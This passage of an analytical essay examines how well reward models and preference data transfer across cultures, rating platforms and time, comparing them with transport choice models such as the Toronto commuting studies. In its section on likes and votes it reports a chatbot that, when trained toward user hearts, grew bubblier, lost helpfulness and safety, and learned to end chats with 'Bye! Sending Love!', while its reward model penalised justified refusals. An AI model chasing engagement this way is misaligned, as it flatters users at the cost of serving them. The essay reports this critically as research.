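Transfer looks best when the judgments are translated, which is almost inevitable because the source and target then share the same opinions. It looks worst on CultureForest, where the right response depends on local norms. Results from people's own preferences fall in between, but there is much less of this evidence. On PRISM, a weak reward model kept about 70% of the local gain on average and a stronger one kept nearly all of it, but the raters spoke English and the responses seldom differed in the values they expressed.

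Humans have checked the AI-made benchmarks, but the benchmarks still aren't local preference data. For CARB, three annotators reviewed 200 questions per culture and confirmed that the chosen responses were culturally appropriate and the rejected ones inaccurate. For CRISP, the AI evaluator agreed with human raters about as well as the raters agreed with each other, but that shows only that people applied the scoring guide similarly. Neither check involved asking a sample of Thais or Mexicans which response they would rather receive.

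Community Alignment would allow a better test, since its annotators judged deliberately varied responses in their own languages, but none of these studies used it to train a reward model on one country's raters and test it on another's. Indian raters would be especially informative, because those who read English share a language with Americans and a country with Hindi speakers. If a model trained on American raters predicted the preferences of English-reading Indians well and those of Hindi-reading Indians badly on the same translated material, language would be a more likely explanation than nationality. Education and income could also explain the gap, because Indians who prefer to read English tend to differ from other Indians in both.

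## Do preferences collected on one platform hold on another?

Raters from the same country with the same tastes can still produce conflicting data if they rate answers on different platforms. A contractor follows a company's guidelines and usually judges answers to other people's questions, while someone using a chat product has no guidelines and judges answers to their own question, which they then have to rely on.

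| Source of the data | Whose question | Instructions | What the person sees | Reason to take care |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hired raters | Usually someone else's | Company guidelines | Pairs the company selected | Pay, and checks on their work |
| Users comparing answers | Their own | Only to pick one | Two answers to their question | Wanting a good answer |
| Likes and votes | Their own in a chat, often someone else's on a forum | None | One answer in a chat, many on a forum | None |

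The participants in PRISM and Community Alignment fall between hired raters and users. They were paid, but they judged answers to their own prompts (*What do Reward Models Memorize?*, 2026).

### Hypothetical trips and real ones

Transport researchers have a similar problem with surveys. They call records of actual trips revealed preference data, and survey answers about hypothetical trips stated preference data. Morikawa, Ben-Akiva and Yamada, in *Forecasting Intercity Rail Ridership Using Revealed Preference and Stated Preference Data*, explain why planners want both. Records of actual trips can't cover a service that doesn't exist yet, and the cost and duration of those trips often rise together, which makes it hard to estimate their separate effects on travellers' choices. A survey can vary cost and time independently, but respondents don't have to act on their answers. In marketing,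 *Reality Check* notes that estimates from survey choices often differ markedly from those based on actual purchases.

Moshe Ben-Akiva and Takayuki Morikawa proposed a way to combine the two sources in *Estimation of switching models from revealed preferences and stated intentions* (1990). The method, joint estimation, gives each source its own utility function:

$$U^{RP} = \beta x + \alpha w + \varepsilon^{RP}$$

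$$U^{SP} = \beta x + \gamma z + \varepsilon^{SP}, \qquad \mathrm{Var}(\varepsilon^{RP}) = \mu^2\, \mathrm{Var}(\varepsilon^{SP})$$

The features *x*, such as time and cost, appear in both functions with the same taste coefficients β. The term α*w* applies only to real trips and γ*z* only to the survey. Both include constants, and γ*z* also covers survey biases and services that exist only in the survey. μ is the survey's scale relative to that of real trips, and is below 1 if survey answers are noisier. The planner estimates all the values together by maximising the sum of the two log-likelihoods. To forecast, the planner uses the function for real trips and adds the survey's coefficient for any new service.

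Bradley and Daly (1994), in *Use of the logit scaling approach*, warn that pooling the sources without the scale factor μ can bias the taste coefficients and make the model's predictions too sensitive or not sensitive enough to changes. They require at least two shared coefficients. With only one, the planner could attribute any difference between the sources to scale and could not check whether tastes were the same.

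Morikawa and colleagues applied the method to a Japanese rail corridor where four of the 26 daily trains had high-grade carriages. They asked bus and car passengers what they would choose if 13 trains had them. The estimated value of an hour of a business traveller's time was about 1,500 yen in the model based on real trips, 400 in the one based on the survey and 560 in the one based on both. These estimates are imprecise, since the time coefficient was not statistically significant in any of the three models.

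The published log-likelihoods can also be used to test whether tastes are the same in the two sources. The separate models total −420.4 and the joint model scores −427.6, which gives a statistic of 14.3 against a 5% threshold of 7.8. The test rejects equal tastes, even allowing for a difference in scale. However, it treats a person's answers to several scenarios as independent, an assumption that *Combining RP and SP data* criticises, so the evidence is weaker than the statistic suggests.

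The constant for rail was 1.66 for real trips but 0.71 in the survey. Morikawa and colleagues suggest that the difference could reflect survey bias, or arise because only people who had chosen the bus or car answered those questions. They used the constant from real trips to forecast that the extra trains would raise rail's share from 73.5% to 77.4%. The model matched current ridership almost perfectly, but its constants guarantee that. The operator had not yet added the trains, so the forecast could not yet be checked against actual ridership.

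Comparisons by hired raters resemble the survey, and what users do in a product resembles the real trips. A joint reward model would use one shared score for an answer's qualities and give each platform its own scale and additional terms. Those terms could, for instance, account for the effect of a guideline that penalises long answers.

The way a platform asks for judgments can also change the scale. Bradley and Daly analysed how about 300 Stockholm bus commuters ranked nine versions of a bus service. In one experiment, the scale fell from 1 for the first choice to 0.73 for the second and 0.22 for the sixth, so people ordered the options they disliked much less carefully. PRISM's participants scored every response, so its data include comparisons between two poor responses, which could make its raters look noisier than they are. Community Alignment's data have no such comparisons because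 participants only picked the best response.

### From one preference dataset to another

*When In-Distribution Gains Fail* tested transfer among three public datasets about helpfulness (Anthropic Helpful, HelpSteer3 and UltraFeedback) and three about harmlessness (Anthropic Harmless, PKU-SafeRLHF and RAIL).

Its main experiments used weak-to-strong training, which imitates people supervising AI systems more capable than themselves. A small teacher model learned from half of a dataset's original labels and then labelled the other half. A student model with 8 billion weights learned only from the teacher's labels. The researchers also trained models of the student's size on original labels, which measures transfer more directly. The table shows the results for Llama-3.1-8B on helpfulness, with a transfer index based on accuracy that uses random guessing as the reference.

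| Trained on → tested on | Transferred model | Local model | Transfer index |
|---|---|---|---|
| HelpSteer3 → Anthropic Helpful | 61.0% | 72.6% | 0.48 |
| UltraFeedback → Anthropic Helpful | 64.7% | 72.6% | 0.65 |
| Anthropic Helpful → HelpSteer3 | 67.8% | 79.3% | 0.61 |
| UltraFeedback → HelpSteer3 | 71.3% | 79.3% | 0.72 |
| Anthropic Helpful → UltraFeedback | 71.5% | 77.3% | 0.79 |
| HelpSteer3 → UltraFeedback | 73.5% | 77.3% | 0.86 |

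The transfer from HelpSteer3 to Anthropic Helpful is even weaker than it looks, because a rule that always picks the longer response would be right on 59% of Anthropic Helpful's pairs, nearly as often as the transferred model. With that rule as the baseline, the index is only about 0.15. Qwen3-8B, the other large model tested, scored 58.4% on the same transfer, no better than the rule.

Models transferred better between the harmlessness datasets than between the helpfulness datasets. On average across both model families, transferred models scored 8.4 points below local models on helpfulness and 2.0 points below them on harmlessness. On PKU-SafeRLHF, the Llama model trained on RAIL scored 96.5%, compared with 89.3% for the local model, although RAIL has less than a third as many training pairs. Perhaps the datasets' labels differ less on which answers are dangerous than on which are helpful.

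Models that were more accurate on the dataset they were trained on were sometimes less accurate on others. Qwen3-8B trained on HelpSteer3's original labels beat the 1.7-billion-parameter teacher by 3.5 points on HelpSteer3 but scored 1.0 point below it on Anthropic Helpful. One Qwen student trained on PKU-SafeRLHF scored 1.2 points above its teacher on that dataset and 0.4 points below it on Anthropic Harmless, though a gap as small as 0.4 points could be due to chance.

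The researchers suspected that training on one dataset damages the language model's existing general knowledge. Their remedy, ANCHOR, keeps a frozen copy of the original model and penalises the student when its internal representation of a response moves too far from the copy's. With ordinary weak-to-strong training, students scored 6.37 points below local models on other datasets. ANCHOR reduced the gap to 5.45 points and improved accuracy on the student's own dataset by about a point.

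Nearly all of the remaining gap comes from the change of dataset. Models trained on the original labels still fell 5.22 points short of local models. Learning from a weak teacher's labels added only 1.15 points to the ordinary students' gap, and ANCHOR cut that to 0.23. The experiments didn't test whether ANCHOR would help a model trained on the original labels. It failed on the hardest transfer, where the Qwen student trained on HelpSteer3 scored 2.6 points below its teacher on Anthropic Helpful.

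These results provide little evidence about transfer between rater populations. The student models were trained on a small model's imitation of the labels rather than on human judgments, and UltraFeedback's original labels came from GPT-4. Even for the models trained on original labels, the prompts and kinds of responses changed along with the raters.

### Hired raters and users

Findeis, Kaufmann and colleagues (2025), in *Feedback Forensics*, compared what raters reward in several datasets. An AI annotator marked which response in each pair showed more of a trait, such as length. The strength of a trait is

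$$\text{strength} = (2p - 1) \times \text{relevance}$$

where relevance is the share of pairs with a clear verdict and *p* is the share of those in which the rater picked the response with more of the trait. If every pair has a clear verdict, a strength of 0.30 means that raters picked the longer response 65% of the time.

In the MultiPref dataset, two experts, two non-experts and GPT-4-Turbo judged the same pairs. Chatbot Arena is a public website where visitors ask a question and vote between two anonymous answers.

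| Who judged | Longer response | More structured formatting |
|---|---|---|
| MultiPref experts | 0.30 and 0.32 | 0.22 and 0.23 |
| MultiPref non-experts | 0.37 and 0.37 | 0.25 and 0.26 |
| GPT-4-Turbo, on MultiPref | 0.38 | 0.29 |
| Chatbot Arena visitors | 0.16 | 0.17 |

The non-experts' stronger preference for longer answers must come from the raters, since everyone in MultiPref saw the same material. Arena visitors appear to care much less about length than any of the MultiPref raters, but they judged different questions and answers. If arena answers differ less in length, the measured preference could be weaker even if both groups had the same tastes. Length is also hard to separate from formatting because longer answers tend to contain more lists and bold text, as *What Wins a Vote?* (2026) notes in its study of Compar:IA, an arena backed by the French government.

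Users know better than a contractor what they wanted from an answer, but a company can't easily check whether they read both answers before clicking. Cai and Li (2025), in *Users as Annotators*, suggest generating the two answers with different models, one better than the other. If a fraction *p* of people would prefer model A's answer, they assume that a user picks it with probability

$$P(A) = \tfrac{1}{2} + \eta\,(p - \tfrac{1}{2})$$

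where η is the user's attentiveness, from 0 for random clicking to 1 for full care. If model A wins 70% of the time among careful people, a user who picks it only half the time is probably clicking at random, and the company can discard that user's choices.

This takes many comparisons per user. In ten comparisons, a careful user has a 65% chance of picking model A at least seven times, and a random clicker has a 17% chance. The method can also misclassify users with unusual tastes as careless. A user who reads closely but likes model B's style half the time looks exactly like a random clicker. In their main analysis, Cai and Li assume that model A's win rate is known and the same for everyone. They suggest that engineers or language experts could estimate it from a few dozen examples. A company that did this would keep the users whose choices most resemble those of its experts, and might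 filter out the differences it hoped to learn from users. Cai and Li propose grouping users or taking their prompts into account when win rates differ.

Asking users what they want is no substitute for observing their choices. *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards* (Chen, Zheng and Zhu, 2026) compared the priorities that 1,396 PRISM participants reported with the ratings they gave. The paper calls these ratings revealed preferences, a term transport researchers might not use for choices with so little at stake. Participants who said they valued a quality favoured models that other people perceived as strong on it, but not responses that scored higher on text measures of it. Length, formatting and refusals, which the survey hadn't asked about, were at least as strongly associated with ratings as the text measures were. Specific requests were more informative. People who had asked for shorter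 answers gave length less weight.

### Likes and votes

*Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (Han, Chen et al., 2025) trained a reward model on the hearts that users of Meta's chatbot attach to messages. Only about 0.1% of messages receive one, often in emotional conversations or at a friendly goodbye. Across ten versions of the chatbot that had not been trained to attract hearts, the reward model's average score correlated at 0.95 with the change in the rate of hearts in live tests.

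They then trained new versions using this reward model and two others based on expert annotators' judgments of helpfulness and safety. In a live test with randomly assigned users, a small weight on hearts raised the rate of hearts by 9.7%, and a larger weight raised it by 28%. If the starting rate was 0.1%, a 28% increase means one heart per 780 messages instead of one per 1,000.

The gain shows that annotator-based rewards alone left room to earn more hearts from users, but it doesn't show that users were better served. Scores for helpfulness and safety fell, the chatbot's tone became bubblier, and in some cases it learned to end conversations with "Bye! Sending Love!" The reward model also penalised justified refusals, because users seldom reward them. Users who gave more hearts on their first day were more likely to return in the second week, but people who already liked the chatbot would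 probably do both anyway.

Forum votes differ even more from the judgments used in training. In *Too Good to Be Real?*, Zhang, Xiang and colleagues (2026) collected 1.17 million answers from Zhihu, Quora and Reddit and ranked the answers to each question by votes. They also asked language models to write answers aimed at four levels of popularity. They scored all the answers for logic, emotion and expression, and trained models to predict popularity from those scores.

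| Trained on → tested on | Rank correlation |
|---|---|
| AI answers → AI answers | 0.95 |
| Real answers → AI answers | 0.76 |
| AI answers → real answers | −0.07 |
| Real answers → real answers | 0.36 |

The model trained on AI answers was no use for predicting real votes. Language models added explicit reasoning when generating answers meant to be popular, but real popularity was associated with emotion and memorable phrasing. Language models asked to judge the real answers directly did little better, with average correlations between −0.13 and 0.18. None of these was a reward model trained on human comparisons, so the experiment tests what language models treat as popular rather than what hired raters prefer.

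A second experiment by Zhang, Xiang and colleagues comes closer to that comparison. They showed 100 people pairs of answers, one written by a language model and the other a real forum answer matched to it, and asked which they would like or endorse. People chose the AI answer in 60% of comparisons, even though they found it less human in 93%. Readers comparing two answers side by side may prefer qualities that don't attract votes on a forum. Votes also depend on how many people see an answer and when, and ranking answers within a question only partly corrects for this.

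### Separating the raters from the prompts

The crossed design suggested for American and Indian raters also works for hired raters and users, if the hired raters judge users' pairs in addition to their usual ones. The company trains three reward models on equal numbers of pairs and tests them all on choices by other users. Suppose the model trained on the hired raters' judgments of their usual pairs ranks 60% of those choices correctly, the model trained on their judgments of users' pairs ranks 64%, and the model trained on users' own choices ranks 67%. Then changing the prompts and responses accounts for four of the seven lost points, and changing the raters accounts for three.

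*How Stylistic Similarity Shapes Preferences in Dialogue Dataset* (2025) used the kind of double rating this comparison needs. People rated conversations they had just had with a chatbot, and three outsiders rated the same conversations as if they had been the user. The two sets of ratings can differ for several reasons, including that outsiders may have different tastes or misunderstand what the user wanted. If users judged other users' pairs, they would no longer have the advantage of knowing what the user meant. To isolate the effect of pay and guidelines, the company could recruit one group of people, randomly assign half to work under contractors' conditions, and show both halves the same pairs.

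## Do preference models stay valid over the years?

A reward model can go out of date even if the company keeps the same platform, instructions and way of recruiting raters. People may change their minds, so that a rater who liked long answers in 2024 prefers short ones in 2026. The population may change as people join and leave. The options may also change, such as when a city opens a metro line or an assistant starts writing a kind of answer that nobody has rated.

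A change in the population can shift choices a lot without anyone's preferences changing. Suppose 70% of commuters from households with a car drive to work, and 20% of other commuters do. If the share of commuters from households with a car rises from 60% to 80%, the share who drive rises from 50% to 60%. A model that includes car ownership predicts this, but if a planner's model leaves it out, the rise looks like a growing taste for driving.

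Most travel surveys sample different people each time, so they can't show whether any one person has changed. Researchers can only control for variables such as car ownership and see how much of the difference between years remains.

### Twenty years of commuting in Toronto

Fox and colleagues had unusually good data for this kind of test, from surveys of the Toronto and Hamilton area in 1986, 1996, 2001 and 2006. Each year's model included between 50,000 and 76,000 commuters. The models jointly predicted which of more than 1,400 zones a person worked in and whether they drove, rode as a passenger, took transit or walked.

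They tried three specifications. The first had travel costs, times and distances, plus constants for the modes and for jobs downtown. The second added the number of cars in the household. The third added age and sex, but the 2001 data lacked the age information it needed. The reference model for the transfer index was hard to match because it reproduced the target year's actual mode shares and average distances.

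Fox later published the final version of the analysis in *Temporal transferability of mode-destination choice models* (2015), and some of the figures changed considerably. The table shows how well the 1986 models predicted choices in 2006.

| Specification | Transfer index, 2014 paper | Transfer index, 2015 thesis |
|---|---|---|
| Costs, times, distances and constants | 0.46 | 0.71 |
| The same plus car ownership | 0.68 | 0.81 |
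| The same plus age and sex | 0.78 | 0.82 |

In both versions, each addition to the specification improved every transfer between years that the researchers could test. The final version shows smaller improvements, because even the simplest model kept 71% of the local model's gain after twenty years. The models still failed the equality tests by enormous margins. For the 1986 model with car ownership, the test statistic on the 2006 data was 2,282, against a threshold of 36. With samples this large, failing the test is little indication of how useful the model was.

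### Which coefficients lasted

To see which parts of the model had changed, Fox and colleagues fitted the same specification to each year's data and compared the coefficients with those from 1986, after correcting for differences in scale. The table gives the average absolute change for the specification with car ownership.

| Group of coefficients | 1996 | 2001 | 2006 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Times and distances | 9% | 16% | 12% |
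| Car ownership | 17% | 29% | 17% |
| Costs | 52% | 161% | 38% |
| Constants | 75% | 244% | 256% |

The time and distance coefficients were the most stable, changing by about 10 to 20% across the specifications. For example, a minute in a car lowered an option's score by 0.042 in 1986 and by 0.046 in 2006. Fox and colleagues conclude that such models should predict the effects of faster travel better than those of price changes.

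The cost figures exaggerate the instability, however. Each model had two cost coefficients, one for cost and one for its logarithm, and when one grew the other tended to shrink. Their combined effect can be calculated from the published values. For a $2 trip, close to the average for drivers in 1986, an extra cent lowered the score by about 0.0029 in 1986, 0.0034 in 1996, 0.0030 in 2001 and 0.0029 in 2006. The estimates for a $1 trip vary more, from 0.0029 to 0.0062. So the response to price changed for some trips, but by much less than the 161% in the table.

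The constants changed most, as one would expect, because they stand for everything the planner didn't measure. In 1986, a downtown workplace scored about 0.5 higher than costs, times and the number of jobs there could explain. By 2006 it scored about 0.1 lower, except for transit users, for whom downtown had become slightly more attractive. Percentages also exaggerate the changes in constants, because some constants started close to zero.

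The scale fell as well. With 1986 set to 1, it was 0.88 in 1996, 0.85 in 2001 and 0.93 in 2006. The change was small, since an option with a one-point lead over another would have been chosen 73% of the time in 1986 and 70% of the time in 2001. But the later surveys divided the region into smaller zones and should have measured travel times more accurately, which should have raised the scale.

Fox and colleagues suggest that commuters' choices had become harder to explain. Between 1981 and 2001, employment grew by 61% in suburban municipalities and by 7% in central ones, and jobs became more specialised. Incomes also grew further apart, and the survey hadn't recorded income. If rich and poor commuters respond differently to cost and a model gives them the same cost coefficient, the error grows as their incomes diverge. In that case the falling scale reflects an omitted variable, and commuters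 may have been choosing as carefully as before.

### Adjusting for rising incomes

Planners can foresee some changes in taste. As people get richer, extra money matters less to them, so a cost coefficient from 1986 should be too large for 2006. The usual correction is to divide it by the ratio of later to earlier real income. In the earlier example, where an hour was worth €7.50, income growth of 25% would shrink the cost coefficient from −0.4 to −0.32 and raise the value of an hour to about €9.40.

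Fox and colleagues compared three ways of treating the cost coefficients in the six possible transfers among 1986, 1996 and 2006: leaving them unchanged, reducing them in line with GDP per head, and reducing them in line with disposable income. With both cost terms in the model, GDP per head worked best in three transfers, no adjustment in two and disposable income in one. With only the logarithm of cost, GDP per head worked best in all six. They used the GDP adjustment for the rest of the study, so the transfer indices above are for lightly corrected models rather than simple transfer.

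The correction is less reliable than it looks. In Fox's final version, it improved four of the six transfers but worsened the two between 1996 and 2006.

Differences between rich and poor people at one moment also poorly predict how preferences change when everyone gets richer. Fox reports that the value of time rises roughly in proportion to income over the years, but that someone with 10% more income than a neighbour values time only about 3% more. A planner who relied only on the income effect in the model would therefore underestimate how much the value of time rises as incomes grow.

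Fox dealt with this using a second data set, from Sydney, where the surveys had recorded income. Commuters' real incomes rose by 32% between 1991 and 2006. Part of the resulting rise in the value of time came from people moving into higher income bands, to which the model already gave a lower sensitivity to cost. Fox estimated that this change in the population's make-up accounted for 12 percentage points, and applied the other 20 to everyone, whatever their band. Those 20 points represent a change in how people within each band chose, which the 1991 data alone could not have revealed.

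### Forecasting the decline of transit

Between 1986 and 2006, transit's share of Toronto commutes fell from 20.3% to 12.7%. Fox and colleagues used the 1986 model with all the variables to predict the 2006 shares.

| Way of travelling | 1986 actual | 2006 actual | 2006 predicted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Driving | 68.0% | 76.0% | 77.2% |
| Car passenger | 9.5% | 8.7% | 11.1% |
| Transit | 20.3% | 12.7% | 9.4% |
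| Walking | 2.3% | 2.6% | 2.3% |

The model predicted the direction of the main shift but overstated it, so transit's predicted share was 3.4 points too low, an error of about a quarter. Assuming no change would have given errors of 7.6 points for transit and 8 points for driving, but it would have been as accurate as the model or better for passengers and walkers. Most of the model's error had appeared after ten years, when its predicted transit share was already 2.9 points too low. The model predicted a 1986 transit share 5.1 points too high when run backwards from 2006.

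The 2006 transit share is too low because Fox and colleagues had to leave out many transit commutes for which the computer model of the network contained no route. The error was therefore probably larger than 3.4 points.

The researchers also helped the model by giving it the actual travel times, fares and car ownership of 2006, which real forecasters have to guess. According to Fox and Hess, planners in Sydney predicted in the early 1970s that the population would grow by 55% by 2001, but it grew by 35%. Their population forecast was therefore about 15% too high, so an error of a few points from ageing coefficients is modest by comparison.

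### Does a model get worse with age?

Fox and colleagues gave two conflicting answers to this question in the same paper. In the abstract, they wrote that "in general the transferability declines as the transfer period increases". Discussing a chart of average transfer indices, they wrote that "there is no link between transfer period and transferability". The averages below combine the published indices for all transfers of the same length, both forwards and backwards in time.

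| Years between surveys | Costs, times, distances and constants | Plus car ownership | Plus age and sex |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.60 | 0.72 | – |
| 10 | 0.58 | 0.71 | 0.75 |
| 15 | 0.55 | 0.66 | – |
| 20 | 0.56 | 0.72 | 0.77 |

The second statement fits these figures better, because the simplest model declines very slightly and the others don't decline at all. In the final version, Fox found no trend over 5 to 20 years and dropped the claim of a decline.

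This is weak evidence that age does no harm, because four surveys make only six pairs of years, with only one pair 15 years apart and one 20 years apart. Quirks in one survey can also hide a trend. Models from 2001 transferred worse than the others, and that survey had treated some ways of travelling differently. In the final version, the 1996 model with car ownership scored only 0.57 on the 2006 data, while the 1986 model scored 0.81.

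Elsewhere, older models did worse. Fox and Hess describe a study by Elmi and colleagues of where Toronto commuters travelled to work in 1996. A model from 1986 achieved an index of 0.97, and one from 1964 achieved 0.84. In Nagoya, Japan, Sanko (2014) fitted models to surveys from 1971, 1981 and 1991 and used them to predict choices in 2001. Fox reports that the 1991 model predicted best and the 1971 model worst, and that mixing the older surveys with the newest one didn't help. A planner who can choose should therefore use the latest survey, but nobody has found a rate at which models lose their value.

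### Other cities and other kinds of trip

Fox and Hess found only six earlier studies that fitted the same model to two periods and compared the results. Kenneth Train, Silman, and McCarthy covered short intervals in the 1970s. Badoe and Miller, Karasmaa and Pursula, and Gunn covered longer ones.

| Study | Place and period | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Train (1978) | San Francisco, 1972–75 | Time and cost coefficients more stable than the rest |
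| Silman (1981) | Tel Aviv, 1972–76 | Good transfer, with times especially stable |
| McCarthy (1982) | San Francisco, 1973–75 | Coefficients stable |
| Badoe and Miller (1995) | Toronto, 1964–86 | Coefficients differed, but index of up to 0.89 |
| Karasmaa and Pursula (1997) | Helsinki, 1981–88 | Three of four time and cost coefficients changed |
| Gunn (2001) | Netherlands, 1982–95 | Good transfer, especially for times and costs |

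Four of the six studies support transfer over time with few qualifications. Helsinki is the clearest exception, where a model failed after seven years. Badoe and Miller's result is the more impressive because it covers 22 years, but the constants and the scale had changed by then, and they changed again in the later Toronto surveys.

Badoe and Miller got their best index, 0.894, from a fairly simple model with constants, times and costs. More detailed models, which divided commuters into groups, scored lower. This seems to contradict the later Toronto work. Fox and Hess suspect overfitting, meaning that the detailed models had fitted chance patterns in the 1964 data.

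That may be right, but a lower index doesn't prove it. When Fox added age and other personal characteristics to a 2006 model of Sydney commuting and applied it to 1991, the model predicted the 1991 choices better than before, but the index fell from 0.85 to 0.80 because the local model improved by more. Comparing how well the transferred models predict is a better way to choose between specifications, and the index is useful only for seeing how much a local model would add.

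The options also changed in Train's study, because San Francisco opened a new rail system, BART, between the two surveys. Train's model from before the opening predicted transit use poorly, but the data had wrong walking times and little information about the new service. The poor predictions are therefore stronger evidence that the options were badly described than that commuters' preferences had changed.

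Most of this evidence is about commuting, so it probably makes models look more durable than they are. Commuting is regular, and people report it accurately. In Gunn's Dutch data, the time and cost coefficients changed by an average of 21% for commuting, 47% for shopping, and 64% for social and recreational trips.

Fox found a similar contrast in Sydney. For models with detailed personal characteristics, the index from 1991 to 2006 was 0.87 for commuting and 0.75 for other trips. From 2006 to 1991, it was 0.80 and 0.41. But the number of zones had grown from 845 to 2,277, which changed the measured length of trips, especially short ones, so some of the apparent change in shoppers' tastes may have come from the new zones. Separate models for giving lifts, personal business and leisure transferred better than one model for all three, perhaps because the mix of these trips had changed. Letting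 tastes vary at random between people did not make the Toronto models stay valid for longer.

A study in Tokyo had far more data but covered only one year. Zheng, Takayasu and Takayasu (2026), in *Do Railway Commuters Exhibit Consistent Route Choice "Rationality"*, used location records from about 1.2 million smartphones a day to identify the rail routes people took to work, and fitted a logit model to each month of 2023. Their measure of scale ranged from 1.19 in October to 1.80 in September. If two routes' costs differed by one unit on their standardised measure, commuters would choose the lower-cost one 77% of the time in October and 86% in September.

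Zheng and colleagues describe commuters' behaviour as stable because the confidence intervals for different months mostly overlap. That is reasonable for the weight on changing trains, which stayed between 0.55 and 0.63. But the weight on travel time ranged from 0.04 to 0.13, and overlapping intervals there may only mean that the estimates are imprecise. The phone company also reset every user's identifier each night, so the study can't show whether the same people kept to the same routes. At most, it suggests that a planner needn't worry much about which month a survey took place.

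### People who change their answers within days

Unlike these studies, *Moral Change or Noise?* (Keswani, Cousins and colleagues, 2025) followed individuals, though over a much shorter time and on a much harder question. Participants saw pairs of hypothetical patients and chose which one should receive the only available kidney. The descriptions gave eight facts about each patient, including the years of life a transplant would add, the number of dependent children, time on the waiting list, drinking habits and past violent crimes.

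Participants took part in up to five sessions of 60 pairs each, over up to two weeks. Six of the pairs came up twice in every session, with the order of the facts and the position of the patients shuffled so that people wouldn't recognise the repeats. The analysis covers the 404 people who completed at least three sessions and passed all the attention checks.

When participants saw the same pair of patients repeatedly, they departed from their own usual answer 6 to 20% of the time on average, depending on the pair. They were most consistent when nearly all the facts favoured one patient, and less consistent when some facts favoured each. Participants who considered more facts were also less consistent, as were those who took longer to decide.

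These percentages understate how uncertain some people were, because the same responses determine each person's usual answer. Someone who flipped a coin each time for a pair shown six times would differ from their usual answer only 34% of the time on average, instead of 50%.

Keswani and colleagues also fitted a separate logit model to each person's answers in each session and measured how often two sessions' models agreed beyond chance. Agreement fell as the sessions got further apart, but the correlation was weak, at −0.12. They then split people at the median for the stability of their answers and for the stability of their models. On both measures, 147 people were stable and 153 were unstable, while about 50 were stable only in their answers and about 50 only in their models.

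Neural networks each trained on one person's choices had an error rate 16 percentage points higher for people who were unstable on both measures than for those who were stable on both. A version of GPT-2 trained on everyone's choices had a gap of only 5 points but did worse overall.

Predictions for the unstable group also got worse over time. The researchers trained a model on one session and tracked its errors in later ones. Errors rose significantly when the training data came from the first, third or fourth session, and the rise fell just short of significance for the second. Errors rose less for everyone else. Some rise was to be expected, because the researchers had defined the unstable group partly by how much its models changed between sessions. Still, the result shows that changes of this size can affect a model within days.

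### Noise or a change of mind?

Suppose a participant picks patient A eight times out of ten in the first week and five times out of ten in the second. The participant may have changed their mind, or may have had a slight preference for A all along and picked A more often in the first week by chance. If the preference didn't change, the best estimate for the third week is the average of both weeks, 65%. If it did, the best estimate is 50%, because the first week's answers are out of date. Twenty answers from one person aren't enough to tell which happened, since chance alone would often produce a gap this large.

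Repeating a pair within a session as well as between sessions helps. Let *p*₁ and *p*₂ be the probabilities that someone picks patient A in two different sessions. Two answers from the same session disagree with probability 2*p*(1 − *p*). If the answers are otherwise independent, disagreement between the sessions exceeds the average disagreement within them by exactly

$$(p_1 - p_2)^2$$

If someone picks A 90% of the time in both sessions, two of their answers disagree 18% of the time, whether or not they come from the same session. If the probability drops from 90% to 60%, answers disagree 18% of the time within the first session, 48% within the second and 42% between the two. The average within sessions is 33%, so disagreement between sessions is 9 percentage points higher, which is the square of the 0.3 drop in probability. This excess is small even though the change is large, so the method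 needs many people or many repeats.

The coefficients are also informative, because carelessness alone would shrink them all by the same factor and leave their ratios unchanged, such as the ratio of the weight on children to the weight on waiting time.

Neither method shows whether a change should count. Keswani and colleagues found that people with stable answers relied on fewer facts as the sessions went on and gave more weight to the one they considered most important. These participants may have worked out what they really thought, or they may have been tired and looking for a shortcut. Their choices would be the same either way, so Keswani and colleagues argue that researchers also need to ask people for their reasons.

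Which answers a model should follow depends on why they changed. If raters were still forming a view, a developer should give their later answers more weight. If they were getting tired, the early answers are better. If the answers merely fluctuated, the developer should weight them all equally. A method that always favours recent data would be right in the first case, but it would learn from answers given by tired raters in the second and waste data in the third.

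A model of a whole population becomes outdated mainly when many people's preferences shift in the same direction, since individual fluctuations tend to cancel out. The kidney study doesn't measure such shared shifts directly. It also covers only two weeks of hypothetical choices by people without medical training, which is little evidence of how the public's preferences between chatbot answers change over three years.

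### A test across years for reward models

No published study appears to train a reward model on people's comparisons from one year and test it on comparable ones from another. The main preference datasets come from different years, but they also differ in their raters, prompts and instructions, so a fall in accuracy between them couldn't be attributed to time.

Chatbot Arena has collected votes since 2023, so a researcher could train a reward model on votes from the first year and test it on votes from the latest. This would measure the total drop in accuracy but couldn't explain what caused it, because the visitors, their questions and the competing assistants have all changed.

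The options raters choose between have probably changed most. In experiments in *LLM Evaluation is a Forecasting Problem* (2026), language models trained on text from one year predicted text from nearby years best and did worse as the gap grew, especially for later years. These results concern changes in text, not preferences, but a reward model has to process such text to score it, so it could fail on new answers even if people's tastes had not changed.

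To separate the three kinds of change, a study would keep a fixed set of prompts and answers and return to it every year or two.

| Who judges in the later year | What they judge | What could differ from the first year |
|---|---|---|
| The original raters | The original pairs | Their own preferences |
| New raters recruited in the same way | The original pairs | Preferences and the make-up of the population |
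| The same new raters | Pairs from current users and current assistants | Preferences, population and options |

Each year, some pairs would appear twice in a session to measure noise. The researchers would then train a reward model on each year's judgments and calculate the transfer index between every two years, as Fox and colleagues did for Toronto. Suppose the first year's model had an index of 0.95 on the new raters' judgments of the original pairs and 0.70 on their judgments of current pairs. People's preferences would have changed little, and the company would mostly need comparisons of newer answers, which it could collect from almost any similar group of raters. If the index were 0.70 even on the original pairs, the company would need to collect judgments from its present users.

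Retesting the original raters could give misleading results. Some would drop out, and those who stayed might not be typical. Others might remember their earlier choices. People who have used better assistants for two years may find both old answers poor and choose between them carelessly, which would lower the scale even if what they value had not changed. Including some pairs in which one answer has an obvious factual error would help detect this, because careless raters would start to miss those errors too.

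Researchers could start testing this without waiting several years. They could recruit new annotators in Community Alignment's five countries to judge its shared sets of answers again under the same instructions. Disagreement among the original annotators would indicate how much a new sample's judgments might differ even if preferences had not changed. Any difference beyond that would be a first estimate of how far preferences had moved.

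## Does modelling differences among raters improve transfer?

When two populations differ mainly in their mix of people, a model that represents how people differ could in principle adjust for it. Planners can include measured characteristics such as income, car ownership or country, and can also let the taste coefficients vary between people without knowing any individual's coefficients.

The usual model of unmeasured variation is mixed logit. It calculates the ordinary logit probability for each possible set of tastes, then averages these probabilities according to how common each set of tastes is:

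$$P(i) = \int \frac{e^{V_i(b)}}{\sum_j e^{V_j(b)}}\, f(b)\, db$$

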